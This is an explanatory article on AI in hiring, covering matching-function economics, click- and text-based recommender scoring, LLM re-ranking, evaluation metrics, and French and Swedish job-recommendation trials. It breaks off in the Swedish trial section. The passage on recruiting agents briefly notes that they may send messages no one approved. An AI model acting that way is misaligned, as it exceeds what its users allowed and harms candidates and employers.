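# AI in hiring and job matching: how the systems work and what they do to workers

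## What a job match is and why matches are hard to make

Artificial intelligence (AI) in hiring is software that helps match people with jobs. It recommends vacancies to job seekers, drafts applications and job adverts, ranks applicants for employers and conducts interviews. Some of this technology is fairly old. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) begins its history of the field with a 2006 recommendation model that accounted for the preferences of both candidates and recruiters.

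Estimates of how many employers use the software vary widely. SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 27% worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting, and 39% in organisations that used it anywhere in HR, rising to 60% among the largest employers. Resume Genius (2026), a company that sells CV-writing tools, got a figure of 87% from 1,500 American hiring managers, but it asked whether they used AI in at least one part of recruitment, so a manager who had a chatbot tidy up an advert could answer yes. SHRM's figure is the better guide to what organisations have adopted. AI use is more common among applicants. In CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), 64% of 3,207 candidates for jobs at British charities had used AI to help with an application, up from just under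 50% the year before.

### Four things that people on the two sides do not know

A match is an agreement between a worker and an employer on a job. Match quality is how well the job turns out for both of them, which neither can be sure of when they agree. Economists study matches because labour markets produce them slowly. In any month, some people are looking for work while employers are looking for workers, often in the same town and trade. If willing workers and suitable vacancies could find and recognise each other without delay or effort, they would pair up until one side ran out. Economists call anything that prevents this a search friction.

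*Looking into the Black Box*, a survey of the economics of matching (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001), attributes matching frictions to imperfect information, differences among workers and among jobs, slow mobility, and congestion from large numbers. Software can help more with imperfect information than with slow mobility. It does little for a welder whose nearest suitable vacancy is 500 kilometres away.

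A job seeker may not know that a vacancy exists. Employers fill some jobs without advertising them, and people who search under their own job title miss related occupations in which they would do just as well. The French public employment service has told job seekers by email that seven firms in ten consider unsolicited applications before they post a vacancy. The email was part of a large trial presented in *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024).

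Job seekers can also know about a vacancy without knowing their chances of getting it. Those in the French trial sent about 40 applications each over four months, and 19% of them found work, so roughly one application in 210 led to a job. Among the firms that the trial recommended, Behaghel and colleagues estimated a success rate of 0.92% per application at firms that past data predicted would hire a lot, and 0.28% at firms predicted to hire little. An applicant would have had trouble telling the two kinds of firm apart from the outside.

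Employers cannot see how able or interested an applicant is, and more applications do not necessarily help. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026), a British survey of over 1,000 HR professionals, found that 58% of employers had seen more unsuitable applicants over the past year, while 33% had seen more suitable ones. Employers therefore look for signals, such as a carefully tailored cover letter. A signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is less burdensome for people who have that quality.

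The remaining friction is a lack of coordination among applicants, and it would persist even if every applicant were qualified and every employer could see as much. Suppose that 100 people each apply to one of 100 identical vacancies, and that they pick at random because nobody knows where the others are applying. The chance that a particular person passes over a particular vacancy is 99/100. The chance that all 100 people pass it over is (99/100)^100, or about 0.366. The chance that it gets at least one applicant is therefore

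1 − (1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.634,

and about 63 of the 100 vacancies find someone. On average 37 vacancies receive no application, another 37 receive exactly one, and 26 receive two or more and have to turn 37 people away. There were enough jobs for everybody, and more than a third of the applicants go home without one.

Mathematicians know this as the problem of throwing balls into urns. For U job seekers and V vacancies, it gives V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^U] matches, and Petrongolo and Pissarides show how the other frictions reduce that number. If only half the applicants are suitable for any given vacancy, and they cannot tell which vacancies suit them, the 63 matches fall to just under 40. Real job seekers do not choose at random, and the model understates how much longer they stay unemployed when they outnumber the vacancies. Still, it shows that better information about jobs or applicants would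 not stop several people from applying for the same job while other jobs get no applicants.

### The matching function

For a whole economy, economists usually give up on modelling each friction and fit a formula to the totals. The common version of this matching function is

M = A · U^α · V^(1−α).

M is the number of hires in a period, U is the number of unemployed workers, and V is the number of vacancies. α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly hires respond to changes in unemployment and vacancies. A measures efficiency. With the same number of unemployed workers and vacancies, a market with a higher A produces more hires.

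In a town with 1,000 unemployed people and 500 vacancies, with A at 0.4 and α at 0.6, the formula gives about 303 hires a month, so each job seeker has a 30% chance of finding work. If the number of job seekers doubles and the number of vacancies stays the same, hires rise only to about 460, and each person's chance drops to 23%. Every additional applicant for the same vacancies lowers the chances of the rest, an effect called congestion. If instead the town keeps its original 1,000 job seekers and A rises by a tenth, hires go up by 30 and nobody's chance has to fall. A hiring tool has to raise A to help the market as a whole and not only its users.

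The value of 0.6 is realistic, since Petrongolo and Pissarides put the plausible range for α at 0.5 to 0.7. Most of the studies in their survey support exponents that add up to one, which means that doubling both workers and vacancies doubles hires. The function describes a regularity in the data, and they admit that no theory convincingly explains its shape. M includes both good and bad matches.

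Economists have long asked whether technology raises A. Petrongolo and Pissarides listed computerised employment offices and internet job adverts among the things that should raise it, and noted how little research there was on the subject. Behaghel and colleagues recount that the first studies of online job search found little improvement, and that more favourable evidence came only in the early 2010s, from observational studies rather than experiments.

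### From vacancy to first months on the job

People drop out at every step of hiring, which is why recruiters call it a funnel. A person sees a vacancy, applies, goes through screening (where the employer narrows down the applicants), has an interview, gets an offer, starts work, and stays or leaves. These steps can involve two kinds of AI. Predictive AI learns from past data to produce a score, a ranking or a probability. Generative AI produces new text or speech. Most generative tools in hiring are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

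At the start of the hiring process, predictive AI determines much of what people see. Recommender systems select which vacancies job seekers see, and similar software searches for candidates for recruiters. An LLM may write the job advert. Job seekers use generative AI most visibly at this stage, to draft CVs and cover letters, and Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) describes chatbots that people set up to apply for jobs on their behalf.

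Screening usually starts with a program that reads the CV and sorts its contents into fields such as job titles and dates. SHRM lists this among the routine tasks for which HR departments mostly use AI, along with scheduling interviews. A predictive model can then rank the applicants. LLMs are now also used at this stage to compare a CV with the employer's list of requirements and write out reasons. This makes the distinction between predictive and generative AI less clear, since an employer can ask an LLM to rate a CV from one to ten, which is a predictive task.

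Some interview systems analyse and score a video of the candidate, while others hold the conversation and may compose the next question as they go. In ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* (2026), a survey by an American job board, 40% of first-time job seekers had encountered AI video analysis and 32% a fully automated interview, compared with 19% and 13% of experienced job seekers. People still make most decisions about offers, and with reason, since none of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei examined establishes that software can safely make the final choice alone. Hiring software has little left to do once a person starts work, but its earlier choices prove good or bad then and as the person stays or leaves.

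Vendors often combine several of these stages into one match score, a number that ranks a person for a job or a job for a person. Zhao and Wei object that this score mixes whether the person meets the requirements, whether they want the job, whether the employer will reply and whether the employer should reply. For example, a nurse may be very well qualified for a night-shift job but have no intention of working nights. A high score could be right about the nurse's qualifications but useless for predicting whether the nurse wants the job.

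### Which outcome improved?

Studies of hiring tools measure different outcomes. The earliest sign of success is a callback, a positive reply from an employer that is usually an invitation to talk. The next signs are a job offer and the job start. Earnings and retention (whether the worker is still in the job some months later) partly indicate match quality. The time a person spends applying also matters, and a tool that shortens it can be worth having even if it gets nobody hired.

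A gain in one of these measures may not improve the others. If a tool leads employers to interview five people per vacancy instead of three, callbacks rise but the number of jobs stays the same. Someone may start work sooner only because they accepted a worse offer. In the standard theory, a job seeker has a reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept. Someone who has a 30% chance of getting an offer each month, and turns down half of offers as too low, has a 15% chance of starting work that month. If they accept any offer, the chance doubles but their expected pay falls. Offers do not always turn into jobs either. Hogarth and McCartney track recruits who back out after accepting an offer, fail to appear on the first day or resign within twelve weeks, though employers reported fewer of them in 2026. Even the time saving is uncertain, because a person who can write an application in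 half the time may send twice as many.

Clicks and applications are even weaker evidence. People click on what a site shows them, so a high click rate partly reflects the site's own choices. In the French trial, a quarter of the people who were sent recommendations clicked on one, but the click rate turned out to be a very poor predictor of how many would find work.

### Experiments, and people outside them

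In ZipRecruiter's survey, 76% of job seekers who often used AI had received an offer, compared with 33% of those who avoided it. This doesn't show that AI more than doubles a person's chances, because the people who use it may be more likely to get offers anyway. In the same survey, 92% of people with graduate degrees used AI in their search, compared with 60% of high school graduates, and a graduate degree may well bring offers by itself. ZipRecruiter acknowledges that better-connected and more confident people may be more likely to use AI.

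A randomised experiment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool. With enough people, the group that gets it and the control group will be alike on average in education, confidence and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the tool. Behaghel and colleagues randomly assigned 800,297 French job seekers, two thirds to receive emails recommending firms and one third to receive none. Both groups had an average age of 39 and had been out of work for about 21 months. Four months later, their job-finding rates differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which chance could easily explain.

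Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only how much better tool users do than other applicants, not whether more people find work. In the earlier example of 100 people and 100 vacancies, an experimenter could give 50 randomly chosen applicants a tool that polishes their applications so well that employers always prefer them to the other 50. Tool users would then lose only to each other, and 79% of them would get jobs, compared with 48% of the others. The experimenter would correctly find a difference of 31 percentage points between the groups. But the total number of vacancies filled would still be 63, as it was without the tool. Users' chances of getting a job would rise by about 16 points, and the others' would fall by about 16. If everybody had the tool, everybody's chances would return to 63%.

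Economists use the term displacement for when help finding work gets one person a job that someone else would otherwise have had. In a model by Olivier Blanchard and Peter Diamond, which Petrongolo and Pissarides summarise, employers always rank the recently unemployed ahead of the long-term unemployed. This ranking similarly changes who gets hired but not how many people do. To detect displacement, researchers have to vary how many people get help as well as who gets it. For instance, they can offer a tool to most job seekers in some towns and to few in others, then check whether the people without it do worse in the towns where it is common.

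## How software scores the fit between a person and a job

Carefully comparing every visitor to a job board with each of a million vacancies would take too much computing, so matching systems work in stages. Fast, rough methods cut the vacancies down to a few hundred, and slower ones rank those. *MixLM* (2025) reports that the ranking system in LinkedIn's job search has to score about 3.15 million items per second. Zhao and Wei point out that if the first search leaves out a qualified candidate, even a perfect final ranking cannot bring that candidate back.

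A sergeant who has run an army supply section for twelve years might apply to be a logistics coordinator at a food wholesaler. She writes on her CV that she "accounted for stores", while the wholesaler asks for "inventory control" in its advert. A recruiter who had served in the army would see the connection at once, but software can miss it at several stages.

### Sorting documents into fields

The software first parses a CV or job advert, sorting its contents into fields. Zhao and Wei cite ResumeBench, a test with CVs in several languages and layouts, as evidence that a language model can return a correctly formatted record with the wrong contents. For example, a parser might take a sergeant's regiment for her job title. They suggest judging parsers by the harm their errors do. A parser that makes slightly more mistakes on average may still be the better choice if it rarely deletes a mandatory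 qualification.

Many systems then map the fields to a taxonomy, a standard list of occupations and skills in which each entry has its own code. The European Commission maintains one called ESCO, and the US Department of Labor sponsors another called O*NET. If the software links both "accounted for stores" and "inventory control" to the code for stock management, it treats them as the same skill.

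The mapping often fails, though. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems it has caused at LinkedIn. A managing director could rank with directors or with vice-presidents, depending on the company. Bloomberg could count as finance, media, technology or software. An outdated taxonomy has no good entry for an "LLM tutor". Liu, Shen and colleagues instead gave the raw text to a language model and skipped the codes. Zhao and Wei still consider taxonomies useful for enforcing strict requirements and for checking afterwards what a system did.

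Hard filters enforce those requirements by removing people or vacancies on grounds such as location, salary, work permits or a compulsory certificate. A filter that treats missing information as a no can reject people who qualify. The sergeant, for example, may hold a military equivalent of the wholesaler's warehouse safety certificate and not have thought to mention it. Zhao and Wei propose that the software mark each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, so that someone can ask her about the unknown ones.

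### Scoring from clicks

Collaborative filtering scores vacancies for a person based on what other people with similar behaviour looked at, without using the text of the CV or the advert. The Swedish public employment service used this method on Platsbanken, the country's largest online job board, in a system that Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built and tested in *How can AI improve search and matching?*. Their choice of data was limited because the usual reading of European privacy law ruled out using official records of people's previous jobs. In a large trial, people who received the recommendations had about 0.7% higher employment.

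The method starts from a table with a row for each job seeker and a column for each vacancy. Each cell holds the number of times that person clicked on that vacancy, and nearly all the cells are zero. The program then looks for a short list of numbers, a vector, for every job seeker and another for every vacancy. To score a pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. It chooses the vectors so that the dot product is close to 1 where there was a click and close to 0 where there was none. In its standard form, the method minimises

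L = Σ C(i,j) · (P(i,j) − x_i · y_j)² + λ · (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²).

Here x_i is the vector of job seeker i and y_j is the vector of vacancy j. P(i,j) is 1 if the person clicked on the vacancy and 0 otherwise. C(i,j) is a weight that is larger for pairs with clicks, because a click is stronger evidence than no click. Someone who did not click may have disliked the vacancy or may never have seen it. X and Y stand for all the job seekers' vectors and all the vacancy vectors. The last term keeps the numbers in them small so that the program does not fit every chance pattern in the data. To find the minimum, the program holds the vacancy vectors fixed while it solves for the job seekers' vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps.

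The Swedish vectors had 128 numbers each, but two are enough to see how the method works. Suppose that people who click on care jobs mostly click on other care jobs, and that warehouse workers behave likewise. A job seeker who has clicked only on care-home vacancies might get the vector (0.9, 0.1). If a home-care vacancy has (0.8, 0.1) and a warehouse vacancy has (0.1, 0.9), the scores are

home care: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

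warehouse: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The table has a zero for this person in both columns, yet the home-care vacancy now scores much higher. The first number came to be associated with care through the pattern of clicks, without anyone specifying the connection.

This method doesn't depend on vocabulary, which could help the sergeant. If other former soldiers have clicked on logistics jobs, she will see those jobs after a few similar clicks of her own. But on her first visit she has no clicks, so she gets no recommendations. Platsbanken's system required clicks on at least three different vacancies in the previous 30 days. It also left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks, to avoid sending everyone to the same popular jobs.

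### Scoring from text

A system that compares texts can score a new vacancy as soon as the employer posts it. An encoder, usually a language model, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. LinkedIn's system, STAR, uses a single encoder for adverts, member profiles and CVs, with a short prefix marking the type of document. Liu and colleagues trained it on 4.5 million pairs of members and jobs. The training moves an advert's embedding closer to those of the CVs and profiles of people who applied, and further from those of other people, especially those who most resembled applicants.

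Because the encoder processes each document separately, LinkedIn can compute an advert's embedding once and store it. Comparing embeddings then takes little arithmetic, so the system can search a huge collection. STAR also combines the embeddings with a network of links among members, jobs, recruiters and courses. Such links help match people who have not looked for work lately and have left few clicks.

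With two numbers again, the wholesaler's advert might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Three people's CVs could compare with it as follows:

- The director of logistics at a large supermarket chain, with (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- The sergeant, with (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80.
- A pastry chef, with (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28.

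All the vectors have length 1, so these dot products are also cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A keyword search for "inventory control" would have rejected both the sergeant and the chef. The encoder scores the sergeant well above the chef because it learned from a large amount of text that the two phrases appear in similar contexts.

### Similar, qualified and willing

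The software has also ranked the director first, though the director is probably the wrong person to call. Similarity shows only that two texts are about the same sort of thing, not whether the person is qualified or wants the job. A qualified person may not want the job, as with the nurse who would not work nights. Mutual suitability requires a person who is qualified and willing, and an employer who wants them. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is common.

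| | Similarity | Chance of wanting the job | Chance of being qualified | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics director | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Sergeant | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pastry chef | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The director could do the job easily but would take a large pay cut. Even if she applied because she wanted a quieter life, the wholesaler might turn her down for fear that she would leave within months. The sergeant has a lower similarity score and is less certain to be qualified, but she is a much more likely match.

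*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a profile's relevance to a search differs from the likelihood that the searcher will act on it. The paper reports how well a model trained only to judge relevance predicted whom searchers would follow or message. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case in which the action happened above one in which it did not, so random guessing would get 0.5. The relevance model got 0.49 for follows and 0.51 for messages. A model trained on people's actions, with information about the searcher and their contacts, exceeded 0.9 on both.

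One remedy is to estimate preference and qualification separately. Kan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *De-conflating Preference and Qualification*, do so in a system called JobRec, which ranks jobs by

score = preference + λ · (qualification − ε).

ε is the minimum qualification that the platform would like to see, and λ determines how much it matters. With ε at 0.5 and λ at 1, the sergeant scores 1.00 and the director 0.54. If the platform raises λ to 3, the director gets 1.52 and overtakes the sergeant, who gets 1.20. The formula at least makes the trade-off visible, whereas a single match score would hide it.

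On average, JobRec's top five recommendations included about 75% of the jobs that suited a candidate's preferences, compared with 34% for an LLM given only instructions and four worked examples. But the test used invented candidates in computer science and 100 job postings. Its answers came from a scoring rule that experts then corrected, so a model can do well partly by learning the rule.

### What clicks, applications and hires record

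Kan and colleagues needed synthetic data because platforms rarely know who was qualified or who was interested. They have logs of behaviour instead. A hire in those logs is the result of several steps:

P(hire) = P(shown) × P(applies, if shown) × P(hired, if applies).

Suppose that half the people who see vacancies for trainee pilots apply, and airlines hire 2% of the applicants. For night-time cleaning jobs at an abattoir, 2% of the people who see the vacancies apply, and employers hire half of the applicants. In both cases, 1% of the people who see the vacancy get the job. A model trained only on hires would learn the same hiring rate for both, even though airlines reject most applicants for the pilot jobs and few people want the cleaning jobs. It would also treat people who never saw the vacancy, or who dropped out partway because they moved house, as failures.

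Clicks are far more plentiful, but they are also affected by a vacancy's place in the list, which has nothing to do with the job or the person. When Borisyuk's team added this position to LinkedIn's ranking model, the model's AUROC for clicks rose from 0.67 to 0.71, a large gain.

Liu and colleagues trained STAR on applications, reasoning that people think about their experience and career before they apply, while a click may reflect only passing curiosity. This is a sensible choice, but applications reflect both what people want and what they believe they can get. In application data, a capable person who doesn't apply because she assumes she has no chance looks the same as someone who isn't interested.

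For the sergeant, these problems can reinforce one another. If few former soldiers saw logistics vacancies, few applied, and a model trained on their behaviour will score such vacancies low for her. She then won't see them either, and the next round of training data will show that she didn't apply. Using hires as training data has a further drawback, because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

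### Ranking with language models

LinkedIn's current search engine combines many of these methods. A member can type a request in ordinary language, which the software converts into standard attributes and reformulated queries. It then compares the embedding of the query with those of up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. In searches for people, the score at this stage depends on similarity, how closely the searcher is connected to a member, and how popular the member's profile is.

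A small language model then re-ranks the top 250 vacancies. It processes the query, the searcher's profile and a vacancy together, so it can pick up relationships that two separate embeddings would miss. The software scores relevance using the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the vacancy is relevant. It uses this score alongside predictions of whether the searcher will click on, apply for or dismiss the vacancy.

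Computing costs affect what the model receives. According to *MixLM*, job adverts have a median length of 900 tokens (words or parts of words), and one high-end processor can score about 290 full-length adverts per second. LinkedIn raised this to 2,200 by having a larger model summarise the adverts and by removing parts of the ranking model. Compressing each advert into a few learned embeddings raised it to 22,000. Scoring 3.15 million items per second would therefore take about 143 processors instead of roughly 10,900. The quality of the ranking fell only slightly, but the compressed version may lose a detail that matters to somebody, such as a weekly night shift. The system also re-ranks fewer results at busy times, about 130 on average, so a vacancy placed 200th in the first search may not be re-ranked then, even if it might be at a quieter time.

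Recruiters' tools can use larger LLMs because they have fewer candidates to rank. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, note that most such systems score one CV at a time. This repeats a lot of work and never compares the candidates with each other. Putting all the CVs into one prompt avoids this, but LLMs tend to favour items in certain positions, can neglect documents in the middle of a long prompt, and may even prefer a candidate labelled "A" to the same candidate labelled "C". One fix is to run the comparison several times, with the CVs in a different random order each time, and combine the results. Du and Liu instead change how the model encodes the position of each CV.

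An LLM can also explain its ranking. This might help the sergeant if the explanation points out that accounting for stores is inventory control. But the LLM could also claim, just as convincingly, that she has experience with chilled food when she does not. Zhao and Wei therefore want each statement in an explanation tied to a passage in the CV, since a plausible reason may have no basis in it.

### Recall and nDCG

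Engineers usually test these systems on stored data before they try them on users. Recall is the share of suitable vacancies that the first search retrieves, regardless of their order. If five vacancies suit a person and three of them are among the 50 that the system retrieves, its recall at 50 is 3/5, or 0.6.

For the final ranking, order matters a great deal, because people look mostly at the top. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each result has a grade for relevance, and the grade counts for less the further down the result appears. A common version divides the grade in position k by log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for the first position, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. If a system lists three vacancies with grades 3, 0 and 2, the total is

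3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.

The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 ≈ 4.26. Dividing the first total by the second gives an nDCG of 0.94. If the best vacancy had come last, in the order 0, 2, 3, the nDCG would have been 0.65.

Both measures depend on a judgment of which results are relevant. At LinkedIn, another language model makes that judgment, grading results from 0 to 4 according to the company's written policy. Its grades agree fairly well with those of human graders, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Compared with the previous system, the new job search raised nDCG for the top ten results by 7.7% and cut the share of poor matches among them by 47%. These are big improvements in relevance as LinkedIn defines it, but the same grader also supplied the labels for training, so the ranking model was trained to match the judgments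 later used to evaluate it. Daily users rose by more than 1.2%, which is independent evidence that people like the search, though not that it gets them jobs.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody can check every pair. Zhao and Wei describe PJB, a benchmark with nearly 300 job descriptions and nearly 200,000 CVs. That makes almost 60 million possible pairs, but the benchmark has only a little over 2,000 judgments that a pair fits. A system that correctly matched the sergeant to a job would get no credit if no one had assessed her for it.

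Even a score based on real behaviour can mislead. In the control group, which did not see the Swedish system's recommendations, 3% of people clicked on their top recommended vacancy on the day the system would have shown it, compared with about 0.001% for a vacancy picked at random. The system was clearly good at predicting what people like. But Le Barbanchon and colleagues observe that the easiest way to raise this score is to recommend popular vacancies, which people would have found anyway and where they face the most competition. A recommendation may help someone more if it is for a vacancy they would never have clicked on unprompted.

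Tests in daily use get closer to what matters. Zhao and Wei include a study of Jobindex, a Danish job board that suggests candidates from its CV database to recruiters. The study followed 41,390 jobs over 17 months and measured whether recruiters adopted the suggestions and succeeded in their task. Only a study of hiring outcomes can show whether the people they found got the job and stayed in it.

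### Agents that search for people and contact them

Some newer tools choose which of these steps to take. Zhao and Wei reserve the term recruiting agent for software that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search, and chooses its next step based on what it has found. They exclude programs that follow a fixed series of steps, even if vendors call them agents. An agent for the wholesaler might ask whether military experience counts, search several databases, find too few people and widen the search.

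Agents bring new kinds of error. They can mistake two people with the same name for one person with an impressive career, rely on a web page that is years out of date, or send a message that no one approved. They are also hard to test, because calculating recall requires a complete list of suitable people on the open web, and none exists. Of the 40 works in Zhao and Wei's review, only two describe systems that deal with candidates directly. One chats with people to get their contact details, and the other conducts voice interviews.

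Commercial use has moved faster than the research. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which works out a job's requirements, searches for candidates and analyses applications, became available in Italian in September 2026, according to Sky TG24's *LinkedIn, arriva Hiring Assistant* (2026). At the end of that month, LinkedIn announced a successor, Hiring Assistant 2. Hutchinson (2026) describes its personalisation and matching as better in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*. In its announcement, LinkedIn said over 20,000 companies were using its hiring agents and promised existing English-language customers a free automatic update, starting in November.

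LinkedIn also reports that recruiters are four times as likely to contact candidates found by the assistant as those found by traditional methods, and that applicants it rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. Like clicks, these numbers don't separate how well a candidate fits the job from how the software presents the candidate. A recruiter may invite an applicant because of the label "top match". The assistant also conducts a first screening of applicants, which takes a median of six minutes.

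OpenAI has announced a competing platform to match employers with people who have AI skills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025) reported in September 2025 that it would launch in 2026, and Fortune (2025) gave mid-2026 as a possible date. OpenAI introduced the first courses of the accompanying certification programme in December 2025. As of early December 2026, it remains unconfirmed whether the platform has opened.

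## Job recommendations and whether they get people hired

Recommenders usually learn to predict clicks, applications or hires. These only approximate what a job seeker wants, which is a good job that they have a reasonable chance of getting. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked out how a list of recommendations should balance how good a job is against the chance of getting it, and tested several lists on almost 50,000 job seekers in France. Other researchers have tested whether recommendations raise employment by comparing people who received them with people who received none.

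### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

In the French model, a vacancy resembles a lottery ticket. The prize is the job's utility, U, which covers pay, hours, the commute and whatever else the person cares about. The chance of winning is p, the probability that an application leads to a hire. The ticket has a price too, because applying takes effort and rejection hurts. A long shot is therefore worth applying for only if the job is very good. The lowest utility that justifies an application is the reservation utility,

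U*(p) = a + c/p.

Here c combines the burden of applying with the burden of being turned down, and a mainly reflects how well off the person would be if they kept looking. The formula divides by p because someone whose applications succeed one time in ten needs ten applications, on average, to get a job, and bears the burden each time.

The surplus, Δ = U − U*(p), is the amount by which a job exceeds this minimum. People also have tastes that no system can observe. One applicant may like a firm because her cousin works there, and another may dislike it for the same reason. The model represents these tastes as a random amount added to the surplus, with a spread of σ, and people apply if the total is above zero. The average value of showing someone the vacancy is then

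Γ = p · σ · log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The part after p is the average surplus, with people who would not apply counted as zero.

Suppose that a history graduate could see three vacancies. A is a curator's job at a national museum, which she would love but probably won't get. B involves running school visits at a local museum. C is in the ticket office of a car park. With σ at 1 and U*(p) equal to 0.2/p, invented values for the three jobs give the following results:

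| | Utility U | Chance of hire p | U*(p) | Surplus Δ | Chance of applying | Chance of applying and being hired | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

For B, the calculation is 0.3 × log(1 + e^1.83) = 0.3 × 1.98 ≈ 0.59, the highest of the three. A ranking by utility would put the curator's job first, although she has only a 12% chance of getting it. A ranking by hiring chance would put the car park first, although she would barely prefer that job to staying unemployed and looking further. So would a ranking by the chance that she both applies and gets hired, because it counts every hire as equally good.

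Ranking jobs by predicted applications does better here, since it puts B at the top. But it places A ahead of C, even though C is worth more than twice as much to her. Her decision to apply shows only that applying is worth the trouble, not how much she stands to gain. The gain from A would be large, but she is unlikely to get it. Bied and colleagues describe this as an inversion problem, meaning that people's interests can't be inferred directly from their behaviour.

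A platform can't observe U directly, but under the model's assumptions it doesn't have to. With σ at 1, the same value can be written as

Γ = −p · log(1 − chance of applying),

so the platform needs only two predictions, one of whether the person will apply and one of whether an application would succeed. When the chance of applying is small, −log(1 − chance of applying) is almost equal to the chance itself, and Γ is then almost the same as the chance of applying and being hired. In the trials, people applied for fewer than one in a hundred recommended vacancies. At that rate the two differ by less than 1%, and the mistake that put the car park first nearly disappears.

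Good recommendations may make people choosier, which the model leaves out. The team shows that this would shrink the benefit without reversing it. Leaving out competition is a more serious problem, because the model scores each job seeker's list as though nobody else were getting one. *Designing labor market recommender systems* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, found that congestion strongly reduced the performance of their hiring algorithm.

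### Testing the rankings in France

The team ran its trials with France Travail, the French public employment service, and started from two rankings of vacancies. The first was based on how well each vacancy matched what job seekers said they wanted when they registered. Occupation and skills made up two thirds of this preference score, distance 10% and pay less than 7%. The second used a hiring score from a neural network trained on past hires. The two rankings had little in common. Among roughly 19,000 vacancies in transport and logistics, a person's top vacancy by hiring score ranked 2,027th on average by preference score, and their top vacancy by preference score ranked 4,403rd on average by hiring score. The median chance of success was about 6% for the top vacancy by hiring score and 2% for the top vacancy by preference score.

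In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten vacancies produced by a randomly assigned algorithm. People responded best to an algorithm that took a shortlist, kept the half with the better hiring prospects, and sorted those vacancies by the job seeker's preferences. They clicked on 4.9% of its vacancies, compared with 4.2% for the ranking based on preferences alone, and rated its top two vacancies 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.2. The trial led to three hires, far too few to compare the algorithms' effects on hiring.

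A second trial, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and added new algorithms. One predicted applications, and another, Vadore.2, combined predictions of applications and hires with information on preferences. Job seekers applied for the vacancies on these two lists about twice as often as for those on the preference list. The researchers then estimated the average Γ of each list, and of the list that would have been best according to their model.

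| Basis of the ranking | Chance of applying | Chance of hire, if they apply | Γ, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Predicted hires (neural network) | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Mixture of Vadore.2 and preferences | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Best list according to the model | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

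Ranking by predicted applications achieves about five sixths of the possible value. The researchers call the remaining gap modest but say it could be much wider where recommendations strongly affect whether people apply. A platform that already predicts applications well has less to gain from the full model than one that only matches vacancies to stated preferences.

The estimates of hiring are less reliable than they appear in the table. About one recommendation in 10,000 led to a hire, so the trial's 310,000 recommendations produced only about 30 hires. In the raw counts, 1% of applications to Vadore.2's vacancies succeeded, compared with 4% for the mixture, the reverse of their order in the table. With so few hires, this reversal may well be due to chance, and the trial is much better evidence of what people will apply for than of whether they get hired.

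It also supports the model's premise that job seekers weigh their chances. Judging by their applications, a fall in the chance of success from 6% to 2% put them off about as much as a drop of 0.5 to 0.8 in the preference score, which runs from 0 to 1. But every participant got recommendations of some kind, so neither trial could measure whether recommendations increase employment at all.

### Sweden's trial with 1.9 million users

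Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested their click-based system against a group without recommendations on Platsbanken, the Swedish job board, from April 2021 to March 2022. They randomised both sides of the market, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Half of the users saw a personal list headed "Suggestions for you", and half of the vacancies could appear on these lists. The system also generated lists for the other users but did not show them.

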